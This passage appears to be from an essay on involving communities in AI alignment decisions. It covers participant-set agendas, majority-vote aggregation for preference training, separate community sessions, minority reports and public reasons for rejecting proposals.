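One remedy is to let participants set the agenda. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose that citizens help define the problem before development begins and that communities be able to veto decisions. Their proposal draws on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, and they have not tested it on a real system. Open agendas also take time, and one workshop participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

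Letting participants set the agenda is not enough if someone else decides how to combine their answers. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) discusses a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The researchers used majority voting to turn people's judgments into pairs of preferred and rejected images for direct preference optimisation (DPO). People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but frequently judged the two equal. Mushkani suggests some of these neutral answers might reflect real disagreement.

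Separate community sessions, as in STELA, let people raise a problem without first having to convince everyone else. For the slur, this means Aboriginal participants could spend the time discussing how people use it instead of explaining that it exists. But the communities do not hear each other in separate sessions. A second stage could bring them together, or circulate each group's reasons to the others, before anyone votes.

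A minority report takes less work. It describes a position that lost, who supported it and why. The developer publishes it with the rules. For the slur, the report might explain what the word means and record that 95% of one group and 10% of the other supported a rule, and that most of the second group did not know the word. The model's behaviour would stay the same, but a later team would know what to investigate. Mushkani recommends keeping records of dissent and giving affected people a way to appeal, since a record that nobody has to act on may change nothing.

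Developers can also give public reasons for rejecting proposals. Some rejections will be right because, as Bergman and colleagues note, the preferences people express can conflict with human rights. A useful reason is specific enough to dispute. The Australian participant learns very little from "not feasible". If the company instead says that its assistant cannot distinguish the slur from an innocent use of the same word, she can offer examples that show the difference.

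Minority reports and public reasons can only cover views that reached the consultation, so they do little for people who were never invited or could not raise their subject. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting the whole process, from the choice of participants to the final result. A company with a limited budget could hold a general vote on its defaults, then spend the rest on separate sessions with the communities that its moderation mistakes harm most. It should tell those communities beforehand which decisions they can change.
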